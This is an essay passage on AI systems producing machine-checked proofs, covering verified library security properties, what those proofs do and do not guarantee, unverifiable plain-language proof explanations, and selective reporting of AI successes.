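Software engineers have used proof assistants for decades, but mostly on small and critical programs, because verification takes so much labor. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found.

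One of the proofs, about a library for RISC-V chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is a much stronger guarantee than ordinary testing gives, because even a limit of 16 bytes would allow 2¹²⁸ inputs of that length, too many to try one by one.

Because of the qualifications in the statement, the proof doesn't cover longer inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or programs that use the library in ways the test programs don't. It also doesn't show that the library gives the right results, since a function that ignores its input and always returns zero would never cause a memory error.

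People who install such a library probably don't need an explanation of why it doesn't crash, as long as they know these limits. An explanation would be more useful to a programmer who wants to change the library, since it would show which parts of the code the safety argument relies on. J. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model on existing seL4 proofs to write new ones with a plain-language reason for each step. The proof assistant Isabelle checks the proof but can't check the reasons, so a programmer could read a false explanation of a correct step.

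### What the cases can't settle

All these results are successes that somebody chose to announce. Tao complains that companies rarely report failures, the number of attempts or the cost. He mentions one exception, First Proof, in which mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but never published. In its second batch, experts judged the answers of four AI systems for correctness and exposition. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. This test gives a better idea of success rates than a list of famous theorems, but it doesn't show how much readers learned.

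The cases also can't show how long it usually takes to understand an AI-produced proof. The four people who received the Aaronson–Ambainis proof had just solved a special case, and the proof drew on ideas they knew. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is only weeks old. Mathematicians haven't found a simple reason for the four-colour theorem in fifty years, so a delay of a few weeks is no evidence either way.

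Finally, correctness is unusually well defined in mathematics. Once people agree on a statement, they can use a proof assistant to check whether an argument proves it, then spend months looking for an explanation without risking a false belief. An overseer deciding about a suspected blood clot or a legal contract usually has no such statement to check, and may have to act on the explanation the same day.
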